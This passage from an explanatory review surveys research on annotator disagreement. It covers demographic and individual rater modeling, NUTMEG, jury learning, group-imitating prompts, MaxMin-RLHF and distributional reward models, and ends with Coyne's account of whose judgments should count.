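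A larger model may do better just because it is larger, so they also built a version with the same layers but with raters shuffled among the groups. The scores below are for predicting whether each rater would call a new comment toxic. They give equal weight to both answers, and 100 is perfect:

| | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
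| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary raters | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

Real groups did no better than random ones. None of the differences between the models was statistically significant, including those for education and sexual orientation.

This is good evidence that group membership adds little once a model has a person's own ratings, about 17 on average in this case. Group membership could still help when nothing else is known about a rater. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested one characteristic at a time and didn't include race or politics, for which earlier studies had found some of the clearer differences. The comments covered toxicity in general, so few may have concerned the groups being compared.

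### Predicting raters the model has never seen

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed the harder case of new raters in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets of American ratings, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety (DICES-350). They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, an ID number for the rater, or both.

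When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Using demographics as well as ID numbers made no substantial difference. Adding raters' identities to group information also substantially improved jury learning, another method of predicting individual votes. But when Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested the model on people whose ratings were not in its training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

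The improvement from adding demographics didn't carry over to new people, though it should have if the model had learned how groups judge texts. To find out why, the researchers compared raters who had a unique combination of the four characteristics with raters who shared a common one. The improvement came mainly from the unique raters, and there was no consistent gain for those with common profiles. If a dataset contains only one Asian man in his fifties with a doctorate, his description identifies him, and the model can learn his personal habits from it.

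Giving the model each rater's ID number also brought its predicted spread of ratings on contested texts closer to the real spread. So the differences between raters must be partly stable, because a model can't learn a person's habits from noise. This is some of the best evidence that the large unexplained variation in Hu and Collier's regressions isn't all error.

In contrast, the earlier study *When the Majority is Wrong* found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and that ID numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues can't explain the conflict but suggest that the datasets or model design may be responsible. The number of ratings per person could be one factor, since an ID number doesn't help until the model has been trained on enough of that person's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, most datasets had 40 to 50 ratings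 per rater, and DICES-350 had about 350.

Describing a rater to a model without training it on ratings is no more dependable. When Hu and Collier gave GPT-4 each rater's characteristics, the share of variance its predictions explained fell from 56% to 53% on Sap and colleagues' posts and from 16% to 12% on Kumar and colleagues' comments. A weaker model, Llama-2-70b, improved from 17% to 40% on the first set but still did worse than GPT-4. On survey questions, the descriptions helped more when people's characteristics were more closely related to their answers.

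### NUTMEG: one label for each group

Developers may still want to know what each group thinks, even if they can't predict its individual members. They then need a way to remove careless ratings without removing the group's view. The Dawid-Skene method treats a consistent minority as error-prone because it allows only one true label per item. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, present a statistical model that allows one for each group instead. It works as follows:

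1. Each item has a true label for each group, and at the start every label is equally likely.
2. Each rater has a competence score, which is the probability that they judge an item properly.
3. A rater who judges properly always gives their own group's label. Otherwise the rater answers from habit, for example by choosing "not toxic" most of the time.
4. The model searches for the labels, competence scores and habits that best explain all the ratings together.

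Suppose that three members of one group rate a comment. One has a competence of 0.9 and says "toxic". The other two have a competence of 0.2 and say "not toxic". Raters who aren't judging properly pick either answer half the time. The competent rater would then say "toxic" with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 if that is the group's label, and 0.05 if it isn't. Each of the others would say "not toxic" with probability 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second:

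Toxic: 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152

Not toxic: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability that the group's label is "toxic" is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or 89%, even though the raters voted two to one against it. Each person's competence score is based on how well their ratings match their own group's labels on other items. Strict raters who agree with the rest of a strict group therefore count as competent, no matter how often another group outvotes them.

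Ivey and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, for which they knew the right answers. They created 150 raters, about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five ratings each. As the two groups disagreed on more items, conventional methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them and did no worse for the majority. NUTMEG's competence scores correlated with the true ones at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that infers a single label for each item.

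NUTMEG had more trouble with small groups. In another simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and raters answered carelessly 10% of the time. The table gives the share of the minority's labels that NUTMEG recovered:

| Ratings per item | Minority is 10% of raters | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
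| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The groups agreed on 80% of items, so using the majority's true labels for the minority would have been right 80% of the time. When the minority made up 10% of raters, NUTMEG was less accurate than that with three or five ratings per item. With five random raters, 59% of items have no rater from a minority that small, and NUTMEG has to estimate the minority's label from other items on which the majority gave the same answer. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group rather than simply collecting more ratings. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when real disagreement was rare, so it can report group differences that are only careless answers.

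They also tested NUTMEG on real data, using American ratings of politeness and offensiveness from POPQUORN. Hu and Collier used the same dataset, as did Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues. They trained classifiers on NUTMEG's labels and checked the predictions against ratings from people who had not contributed to the training data. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than majority votes, MACE or the raw ratings when the groups were based on age, education or gender, but not race. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than any other.

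Ivey and colleagues conclude that the offensiveness ratings contain no systematic differences between the groups. That is hard to reconcile with the regressions, in which persona variables explained more of the variation in offensiveness (2.9%) than in politeness (1.4%), though both figures are small. NUTMEG's advantage on politeness may come from its classifier's design rather than from group differences. The classifier had a separate output for each group, while the classifiers trained on majority votes and MACE labels had a single output. Shuffling the raters among the groups, as in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, would show whether the real groups mattered.

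NUTMEG's biggest difficulty is its assumption that every competent member of a group would give the same label. Ivey and colleagues accept that real groups vary more than this. In DICES-350, 70% of Black raters called the lynching exchange unsafe. NUTMEG would probably make "unsafe" the label for Black raters and treat the other 30% of their answers as careless. If some of these raters disagreed with their group on many conversations, their competence scores would fall, just as a strict minority's reliability does under Dawid-Skene. The assumption fits poorly when members of a group agree with each other hardly more than they agree with outsiders, which was true of most groups in the GRASP analyses.

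A developer could instead group raters who tend to give similar ratings. NUTMEG accepts such groups, and they should fit its assumption better than broad demographic ones. Ivey and colleagues didn't test this, and such a group might consist of careless raters with the same habit.

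## Jury learning and other models that keep raters apart

A developer who doubts NUTMEG's assumption that a group has one view can model every rater separately and decide afterwards whose predicted ratings to use. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Jury Learning*. Their system uses each person's past ratings to predict how that person would rate a new comment. The developer fills the 12 seats of an imaginary jury, for example with six women and six men, and the predicted ratings of the people in those seats determine whether the comment counts as toxic. The developer can change the jury composition, meaning the number of seats for each kind of rater, without collecting new labels.

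### From a comment to a verdict

The design borrows from recommender systems. A film website predicts what a user will think of a film from that user's other ratings and from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Comments are harder in one respect, because nobody has rated a new comment yet, so the system has to rely on its text. It works as follows:

1. A language model called BERTweet turns the comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
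2. The system also has an embedding for each rater and for each group the rater belongs to, such as women or conservatives. It learns these from the ratings.
3. A neural network combines the embeddings and predicts the rater's score for the comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
4. The system fills the 12 seats at random with raters who match the composition, and averages their predicted scores.
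5. It repeats the fourth step to get 100 juries. The median of their averages is the verdict, and a verdict of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more means "toxic".

The group embeddings help when a person has rated few comments, and the individual embeddings capture how that person differs from others in the same groups. Gordon and colleagues modeled individuals partly to avoid the ecological fallacy.

Suppose that the composition gives five seats to group A, five to group B and two to group C. One of the sampled juries has these predicted scores:

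| | Predicted scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Group B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Group C | 1.5, 2.1 | 3.6 |

The jury's average is 10.6 / 12 = 0.88. If four more juries have averages of 0.71, 0.84, 0.95 and 1.06, the median of the five is 0.88, and the verdict is "not toxic". One of the five juries, the one with an average of 1.06, would have reached the opposite verdict. The system shows this share to the developer, who could send close cases to a human moderator.

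Taking the median limits the error when the model's predictions are badly wrong for a few people, since they sit on only some of the juries. It doesn't help when the model misclassifies the comment itself. If it classifies a friendly joke as an insult, the predicted scores of nearly all the jurors will be too high, and so will the median.

### Changing the seats

To show developers how much a verdict depends on the jury's composition, Gordon and colleagues' system can search for a counterfactual jury, the one that reverses the verdict with the smallest change in seats. It measures a change by squaring the number of seats each group gains or loses and adding the squares.

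In the jury above, the average predicted score is 0.6 for group A, 0.8 for group B and 1.8 for group C. If these averages hold for the groups as a whole, the options are:

| Seats for A, B and C | Average score | Verdict | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2 | 0.88 | not toxic | – |
| 4, 5, 3 | 0.98 | not toxic | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1.07 | toxic | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| 3, 5, 4 | 1.08 | toxic | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 |

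The counterfactual jury has four seats for each group. Because the seat changes are squared, taking one seat from each of two groups counts as a smaller change than taking two seats from the same group. Moderators who can't agree whether group C should have two seats or four would learn that the verdict on this comment depends on the answer. They wouldn't need to settle the argument for a comment that gets the same verdict under every reasonable jury composition.

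The jury's composition can also depend on the comment. Gordon and colleagues suggest keeping six seats fixed and giving the other six to women if the comment contains the hashtag #MeToo, or to Black raters if it contains #BLM. This would give more influence to the people most likely to recognise the abuse. Hashtags are a crude test, though, since much abuse of women doesn't contain one, and a comment with #MeToo may be an attack on men.

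### Errors for individuals and for juries

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings and tested it on 5,000 other comments from the same dataset. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a person's predicted score and their real one:

| | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Standard classifier, with one prediction per comment | 0.90 |
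| Jury learning with group information only | 0.81 |
| Jury learning with group and individual information | 0.61 |

Group information alone reduced the error by 0.09, about a third of the full reduction of 0.29. The rest came from knowing the individual rater. Even the 0.09 may overstate how much the groups matter, because a model can use a rare profile to recognise a person, as Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found with other datasets. This dataset records seven characteristics, including education, parenthood and the importance of religion, and some combinations probably fit very few people.

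The standard classifier also served some racial groups much worse than others:

| | Raters | Error of the standard classifier | Error of jury learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The standard classifier's error was 35% higher for Black raters than for Asian raters, and jury learning reduced this gap to about 5%. The gap may have arisen because Black raters' average scores differed from everyone else's, or because Black raters differed more among themselves. Jury learning would help in either case because it models each rater separately.

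Gordon and colleagues tested whole juries on 550 comments, each rated by ten people. They compared the average of the ten predicted scores with the average of the ten real ones. The error was 0.27, versus 0.41 for the standard classifier. This advantage comes from knowing which ten people were on the panel. Gordon and colleagues point out that each person strongly affects the average of such a small group, so the advantage would probably shrink for the average of thousands of people.

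If the model's errors in predicting individual raters were independent, averaging ten predictions would reduce an error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The higher figure of 0.27 suggests that the model also misjudged some comments in the same direction for most of the panel, an error that sampling more juries can't correct.

These tests compared each prediction with a rating by the same person. A developer who gives two jury seats to Black women wants to know what Black women in the community would think, but the system predicts the ratings of Black women who happened to be in the dataset. Testing whether it works for that purpose would require ratings from other members of the same groups.

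### Moderators choose their juries

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators, most of them from communities on the chat platform Discord. They asked each to fill a 12-seat jury for an imaginary platform, choosing jurors by gender, race and political affiliation. Two moderators used the option "Other" to mean "anyone", so the analysis covers 16 juries.

The raters behind the standard classifier were 74% White, equivalent to about nine seats on a jury of 12. The moderators' juries had about nine non-White jurors, 2.9 times the share among those raters, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Thirteen of the 16 moderators cited diversity, equal representation or fairness as a reason, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

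The form probably influenced these choices. It listed seven racial categories, and the average jury included 5.7 of them. One seat for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders is 8% of a jury, which is many times their share of the American population. A moderator could add that seat by working down the list. The 18 moderators were also a narrow group, mostly White and all under 35.

Replacing the standard classifier with the moderators' juries changed 13.6% of classifications on average. Two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

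However, switching to a jury changed both the composition and the model. The two models made different predictions even for the same ten people, so a jury with the dataset's original composition would also have changed some classifications. Gordon and colleagues didn't report a comparison with such a jury, so the 13.6% can't all be attributed to the moderators' choices.

### Jurors who never took their seats

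Jury learning can only seat people whose ratings it has learned from. It has no individual embedding for a new rater, so it would have to rely on the person's groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, information about groups hardly improved predictions for new people. A community that wants its own members on the jury would have to ask them to rate comments first, and each person in Kumar and colleagues' dataset rated at least 20. The jurors' opinions also stay as they were at the time of the ratings, even if people's views of a word have since changed.

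Small groups are also difficult to model, and the dataset includes only 54 Hispanic conservative men. Where the model has little data on them, it relies on ratings from people who rated similarly, most of whom belong to larger groups. Gordon and colleagues warn that this may go too far and erase unusual views, while the developer believes that the jury represents those views. The low error for Hispanic raters is reassuring, but it is an average over all kinds of comments. If few test comments contained slurs against Hispanic people, a model could predict these raters' reactions to swearing well and still misjudge their reactions to such slurs.

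The system excludes any group that has too few members for repeated sampling. In the moderator study, Gordon and colleagues dropped about 4% of the requested juror types for this reason.

The comparison with a real jury is also loose. Real jurors know they are deciding a case, and they hear one another's reasons before they vote. The people in this dataset rated comments for researchers. They didn't agree to have predictions of their opinions decide which posts a website removes, and they can't object if a prediction is wrong. Gordon and colleagues chose to leave out deliberation, and note that discussion can make a group more extreme as well as better informed.

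The jury learning interface shows each juror's background and past ratings. This makes a verdict easier to check, but it also makes jurors easier to identify. The paper recommends warning future raters that someone might recover private details about them from the data, such as their sexual orientation.

Most existing datasets couldn't supply a jury. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 33 report raters' genders, 33 their ages, 18 their education and three their political leanings. So at most three could support a jury with seats for liberals and conservatives. Jury learning requires each rater's characteristics, and even these datasets may give only totals for the whole pool. Many pools are also too small. Outside crowdsourced projects, datasets that give each item to only some of their raters have between three and 50 raters, too few for many different juries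 of 12.

For new datasets, Gordon and colleagues suggest giving raters a short survey before they start. For existing datasets, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how much they agree, which requires no personal information. But the clusters have no descriptions, so a developer who wants to give one four jury seats would first have to work out whose view it represents.

### Other models of several raters

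The idea of predicting each rater separately slightly predates jury learning. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority voting can produce inconsistent labels even when each rater is consistent. If different people rate two similar sentences, only one may be labelled as hate speech. The paper proposes a model with shared layers for the text and a separate output for each rater, a design that Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues later used to test group layers. The model matched or outperformed standard models on seven subjective tasks. The spread of its predictions also reflected real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty did.

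Sharing most of the layers avoids training a full model for each person, which *Beyond Majority Voting* describes as often impractical. But each output is still trained on only one person's ratings, and a pool like Kumar and colleagues' would require 17,280 outputs.

Later designs make more use of groups. Xu, Derricks and colleagues, in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, divide the network into smaller "experts". A selector takes the text, the rater and the rater's demographics as input, picks the most relevant experts and combines their predictions. The same comment can therefore go to different experts when the rater is a young woman than when the rater is an older man. The model was competitive across demographic groups and did especially well on datasets with high disagreement.

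The model in Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease's *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (2026) uses the rater's group and the group that the comment is about, but no information about individual raters. It includes the comment's target because a Black rater's knowledge may matter more for a comment about Black people than for one about Muslims. Eight groups of raters and eight targets make 64 combinations, many of which would have very few ratings. So the model has one component for each group of raters and one for each target, 16 in total, and adds their effects. A developer can then give extra weight to the predictions for whichever group a comment targets, much as a developer using jury learning can reserve seats for that group.

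Gupta and colleagues report better predictions on two toxicity datasets, and their approach better protects raters' privacy. But leaving out information about individual raters could substantially limit the improvement. When Gordon and colleagues removed that information from jury learning, about two thirds of its improvement over the standard classifier disappeared.

Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, train a model called DiADEM to predict how divided raters will be. Suppose five of ten raters call a conversation unsafe (1) and five call it safe (0). A model that predicts 0.5 for all ten has the right average, but its predictions have a variance of 0, while the ratings have a variance of 0.25. DiADEM's training penalises this difference. DiADEM also learns a weight for each demographic characteristic, which shows how much that characteristic affects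 the predictions.

On DICES, the predicted disagreement correlated at 0.75 with the real disagreement, so it accounted for about 56% of the variation in disagreement between conversations. Developers can use such predictions to decide which conversations need more ratings. Race and age received the largest weights, both on DICES and on a dataset about political offence. The result for age fits Homan and colleagues' finding that younger raters were stricter. But DICES has few raters, so one or two unusual people could strongly affect what a model learns about a small group. The weights would be more convincing if they also improved predictions for raters outside the training data.

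None of these models shows why a rater would call something unsafe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* addresses this by fitting a separate model to each DICES-350 rater, based on concepts that people can read, such as whether the chatbot asked a follow-up question. A developer could then see that one juror objects to medical advice and another to any mention of race. But the models cover all 123 people originally recruited, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work, and a model fitted to careless answers can also appear to show a policy.

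### Prompting a language model to imitate a group

All these systems need ratings from real people. A cheaper method is to prompt a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree, but the results have been poor, as in Hu and Collier's tests of GPT-4. Shetty and colleagues found that prompted models failed to reproduce the pattern of human disagreement even when they reasoned step by step.

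Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, studied which groups this method helps. They tested 23 openly available models on American ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without a description of a group of raters in the prompt. For each text, they recorded the probability a model gave to each of five answers and compared these probabilities with the group's real answers on Santurkar and colleagues' scale, where 1 is a perfect match.

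Without a description, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding one improved the match for ten of the 11 base models, which have learned only to continue text. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average effect on these models was close to zero, but it was positive for White raters and men and negative for Black raters, Asian raters and women. The harm was greatest for offensiveness. The table shows the effects on instruction-tuned models, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

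| Group in the prompt | Real difference from the average rating | Change in the model's rating | Change in the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |

A fall of 0.074 is equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one step further from the group's real answers. The match fell more for Black women, by 0.087.

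Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the descriptions trigger stereotypes. The result for women supports this, since women's ratings were almost exactly average but the models rated comments as more offensive when given a description of a woman. For Black raters, the models' ratings moved in the right direction but too far. This overshoot alone wouldn't have worsened the match, because a model that started at the true average and rose by 0.080 would have ended only 0.028 above Black raters, closer than it began. The match probably worsened because instruction-tuned models already rated the comments as too offensive, and the description raised their ratings further.

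Larger models were better judges overall but no better at using the descriptions. Base models improved more with the descriptions, but only by 0.014 on average, and without them they scored 0.077 lower than the instruction-tuned models. The evidence covers three English tasks with about six ratings per text, so the figures for any one group rest on few people per text. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and commercial systems may behave differently.

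These results cast doubt on using a language model to make up for missing raters. Xu and colleagues tested whether artificial ratings from prompted models could fill gaps in sparse demographic data. The gaps are often in minority groups, which instruction-tuned models imitated worst.

### MaxMin training for two groups

Developers can also keep raters apart when they train on preference labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Low-income students may depend on that information to afford college. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes, and that three replies are worth the following to each group, on a scale from 0 to 10:

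| | High-income students | Low-income students | Average over all students | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the grant | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| One sentence about it | 5.5 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| A full explanation | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 |

The reply with one sentence has the highest average. But if each student picks the better of two replies, the reply that doesn't mention the grant beats each of the others 80% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard Bradley-Terry training, with all pairs compared equally often, ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a reply wins. The shares here are 80%, 50% and 20%, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant. The choices don't show that high-income students gain half a point from the omission while low-income students lose six. The rule also gives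 raters a reason to lie, for instance by always voting against the main rival of their favourite reply.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose training for the group that does worst. They first sort raters into clusters with similar preferences and fit a reward model to each cluster, alternating between improving the clusters and improving the reward models, much as Dawid-Skene alternates between labels and error rates. They then train one language model to make the lowest of the clusters' rewards as high as possible. In the example, this selects the reply with one sentence about the grant, whose lowest value is 5.5.

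They also prove that a model trained on a single reward must fall short of what is best for a group, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. Other things being equal, this minimum is 1.8 times as large for a group with 10% of the raters as for one with 50%. They call this an impossibility result, and it applies to any single reward fitted to the pooled choices. It doesn't imply that MaxMin satisfies everybody, since one language model must still be a compromise between different preferences.

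Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin on film reviews. A simulated majority preferred positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority preferred short ones and didn't care about tone. Trained on a single reward, GPT-2, an early language model, learned to write very positive reviews but not to keep them short, because the majority's indifference to length had weakened the minority's preference. They report that MaxMin served both groups better, and that it also outperformed existing methods on a larger model with seven billion parameters. But a review can be both short and positive, so groups that want opposite answers would be a harder test than the film reviews.

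MaxMin also has to compare rewards between groups, and preference labels don't provide a common scale. Adding 5 to all three of the low-income students' values wouldn't change their choices, but their values would become 6, 12 and 14. The lowest group values for the three replies would then be 6, 5.5 and 3, so MaxMin would select the reply that doesn't mention the grant. A developer can avoid this by setting each group's average reward to zero, which restores the compromise in this example. But doing so also sets how one group's losses are weighed against another's, and preference labels can't determine what that weighting should be.

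The method takes more computation than ordinary training because it needs several reward models and repeated rounds of sorting and fitting. The developer also has to decide how many clusters to look for. Because the objective doesn't weight clusters by size, a small cluster of careless or malicious raters could have as much influence as a large one.

### Rewards with a spread

Distributional reward models give each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In the college example, the reply that doesn't mention the grant would have an average score of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while the compromise, which mentions it in one sentence, would have 5.8 and 0.6. From the larger spread, the developer can tell that the first reply suits some people much better than others, even if nobody recorded the students' incomes. A cautious developer could subtract the standard deviation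 from the average, which would give scores of 3.0 and 5.2 and put the compromise further ahead.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such a model on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the one that better avoided harm. The training data didn't include which instruction each rater had followed, but the model's scores were still most uncertain where the two aims conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, exploit this conflict. Penalising answers with uncertain scores greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred the harmful reply. This is good evidence that the method can find hidden disagreement, but the disagreement was between two sets of instructions, which may be easier to detect than a difference between two groups of people.

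A model can't easily learn the spread of raters' scores from their choices alone. If the scores follow bell curves, the share of raters who prefer one reply depends on the gap between the two replies' average scores divided by the combined standard deviation. A gap of 1 with a deviation of 1 predicts that 84% of raters will prefer the reply with the higher average, and so does a gap of 2 with a deviation of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding rough labels of each reply's quality, so developers have to collect more than comparisons.

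A bell curve also can't represent two opposed groups of raters. If half the raters give a reply 1 out of 5 and half give it 5, the curve is centred on 3, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model whose predictions can have several peaks, and compares them with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. The predictions had multiple peaks more often when raters were divided on a reply. However, HelpSteer2 has at most five ratings per reply, and so few ratings can easily form two clusters by chance.

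*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a more expensive approach, which learns a set of reward functions without first sorting the raters into groups. If 62% of raters prefer one answer to another, about 62% of the reward functions should score that answer higher. The developer then trains a separate language model on each function. Somebody also has to decide which model answers which user. Choosing at random would reproduce the split among the raters, but a person who asked twice about disciplining a pet might get a refusal the first time and a list of methods the second.

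## Whose judgments should count, and on which questions

A developer who can model every rater separately still has to decide whose judgments to follow. Coyne argues that the choice depends on what the raters are there to do, and he distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to settle. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn a fact or the community's opinion. In the authority role, a group of raters decides on behalf of the public, and the designers have to follow the decision even if they disagree.

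Suppose that 100 randomly chosen Americans judge a chatbot's joke, and 70 say that it shouldn't tell such jokes. If the designers treat the answers as evidence of public opinion, they still make their own decision, but if they have given the group authority, they must stop the jokes. Coyne thinks a lone rater never has this authority, but a group can have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the company has agreed to follow their judgments. He argues that raters can have power over the company even though they answer to it and are paid by it, because governments create independent agencies that supervise the government itself.

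The roles call for different raters, questions and checks:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which output best fits company policy | Gold labels, agreement between raters | One label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the output is true, given what they know | Agreement between raters | One label is usually enough |
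| Evidence about community standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the output offensive | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should be able to produce the output | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

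Agreement among raters is a poor check on their work where the public is divided, so developers have to catch careless raters another way, such as by repeating some items.

### Authority and the removal of dissenters

Coyne holds that raters can't have authority if the designers select them for agreement, train them on the designers' own examples, or overrule them when they dissent. Their only claim to authority is that they represent the public, and these practices make them represent the designers instead.

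A screening test can reverse the public's decision. Suppose 60% of the public wants a chatbot to answer a certain kind of question and 40% wants it to refuse, as the designers do. The designers screen applicants by comparing their labels with the designers' own. Of the people who favour refusal, 90% pass, but only 40% of the others do. The pool then has 36 people who favour refusal for every 24 who don't, so it votes 60% to 40% to refuse. If the company announces that the public chose this policy, it shifts the blame for its own decision onto people who had no real say. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

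Removing raters who click at random is different from removing dissenters, because random answers don't reflect anyone's view. But a developer may struggle to tell the two groups apart. In DICES-350, for example, unusually frequent disagreement was one of the grounds for flagging raters.

Some roles can be combined. If the designers simply want to follow community standards, raters who report those standards also carry out the designers' wishes. A group can also have authority partly because it tends to be right, which is one argument for obeying juries.

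### Choosing a role

Coyne first asks what would make an answer correct. If the answer is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, raters should supply evidence about the fact. If it depends on what a community believes or values, as he thinks it does for offensiveness, they should supply evidence about the community. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the question, the designers can either extend their own judgment or give authority to a representative group.

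Companies have an interest in how their products talk to users, which favours extension, especially for style. Extension also keeps the company clearly responsible for any harm. But decisions that greatly affect the public are more legitimate when a representative body makes them, which favours authority. Coyne therefore recommends splitting a task such as rating "harmlessness" into separate questions, each with its own raters and method.

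These criteria work well for a medicine's dose or a chatbot's tone of voice. They are less useful when the company's interests conflict with the public's, because Coyne gives no rule for weighing them. In one of his examples, he would also let the public decide whether a chatbot says who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuses to answer, although he accepts that the result is a fact. If enough people believed a falsehood about the result, they could vote for refusal, and users would not get the correct answer. His first criterion is a good reason not to put well-established facts to a vote.

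Somebody also has to classify each question and decide how to weigh the answers when the most helpful output is also the riskiest. Coyne suggests applying the three roles to the weighing as well. But raters can't settle every earlier question about raters, so at some point somebody, usually the company, has to decide without them.

### Four cases

Suppose a chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller. Raters who accept the answer do so because they don't know the safe dose, not because they have a different standard from those who reject it. Hiring more raters like them won't help. The developer should ask pharmacists or check a reference work, and store one label. Whether a chatbot should give doses to strangers at all is a separate question about caution.

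The remark about not liking Black doctors is harder to classify. In Sap and colleagues' study, raters with racist beliefs found such posts less offensive. But asking whether a post is "offensive" can mean at least three things. If the developer wants to know how many Americans object to the post, the sample should include people with racist beliefs, and the result should be a percentage. If the question is whether the post demeans Black doctors, those people are poor judges. If the question is whether the post breaks a site's rule against racial contempt, raters should apply the rule regardless of their own feelings.

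A classifier that removes posts needs a published rule. Coyne would consult community standards about offensiveness, but by those standards a post becomes less offensive as more of the community shares the prejudice behind it. A rule avoids this problem, and publishing it means the company has to defend it openly.

Lawyers or doctors can check the factual parts of a chatbot's answer about abortion, such as what the law in the user's state allows. People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. No expert can settle that, so Coyne's criteria point towards authority. But the wording of the question raters are asked matters. If a representative sample votes 55% to 45% on the morality of abortion, the chatbot will give everybody the majority's view. The developer could instead ask whether the chatbot should take a side. People who disagree about abortion may well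 agree on that, since both Republicans and Democrats tended to find neutral answers less slanted.

Disagreements about caution involve both how likely harm is and how much helpfulness to give up to prevent it. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One rater imagines a worried parent and another imagines a poisoner. Evidence could narrow this gap, such as data on how often these questions precede harm and whether product labels already give the answer. But two raters who accept the same estimates may still disagree about how many useful answers are worth withholding to prevent one injury.

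For that second disagreement, it matters who bears the risk. If a reply, such as a frightening story, could do no more than upset the person who asked for it, the company can set a default and let users change it. If the reply could help somebody poison a neighbour, the risk falls on people other than the company and its customer, and a representative group has a better claim to set the limit. The company should still be responsible for how its model applies that limit.

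### Extra weight for targeted groups

A post about Black doctors affects some readers far more than others, which is one reason to give those readers' ratings more weight. Of the 16 moderators whose juries Gordon and colleagues analysed, seven based a group's influence on its experience or knowledge of the issue, six on its history of marginalisation or harm, and four on whether the sample comments targeted it. Coyne connects the argument from knowledge with standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position affects what they can know. On this view, outsiders often can't foresee how a decision will harm a group. A group also has a distinct grievance if it loses every vote rather than only an occasional one.

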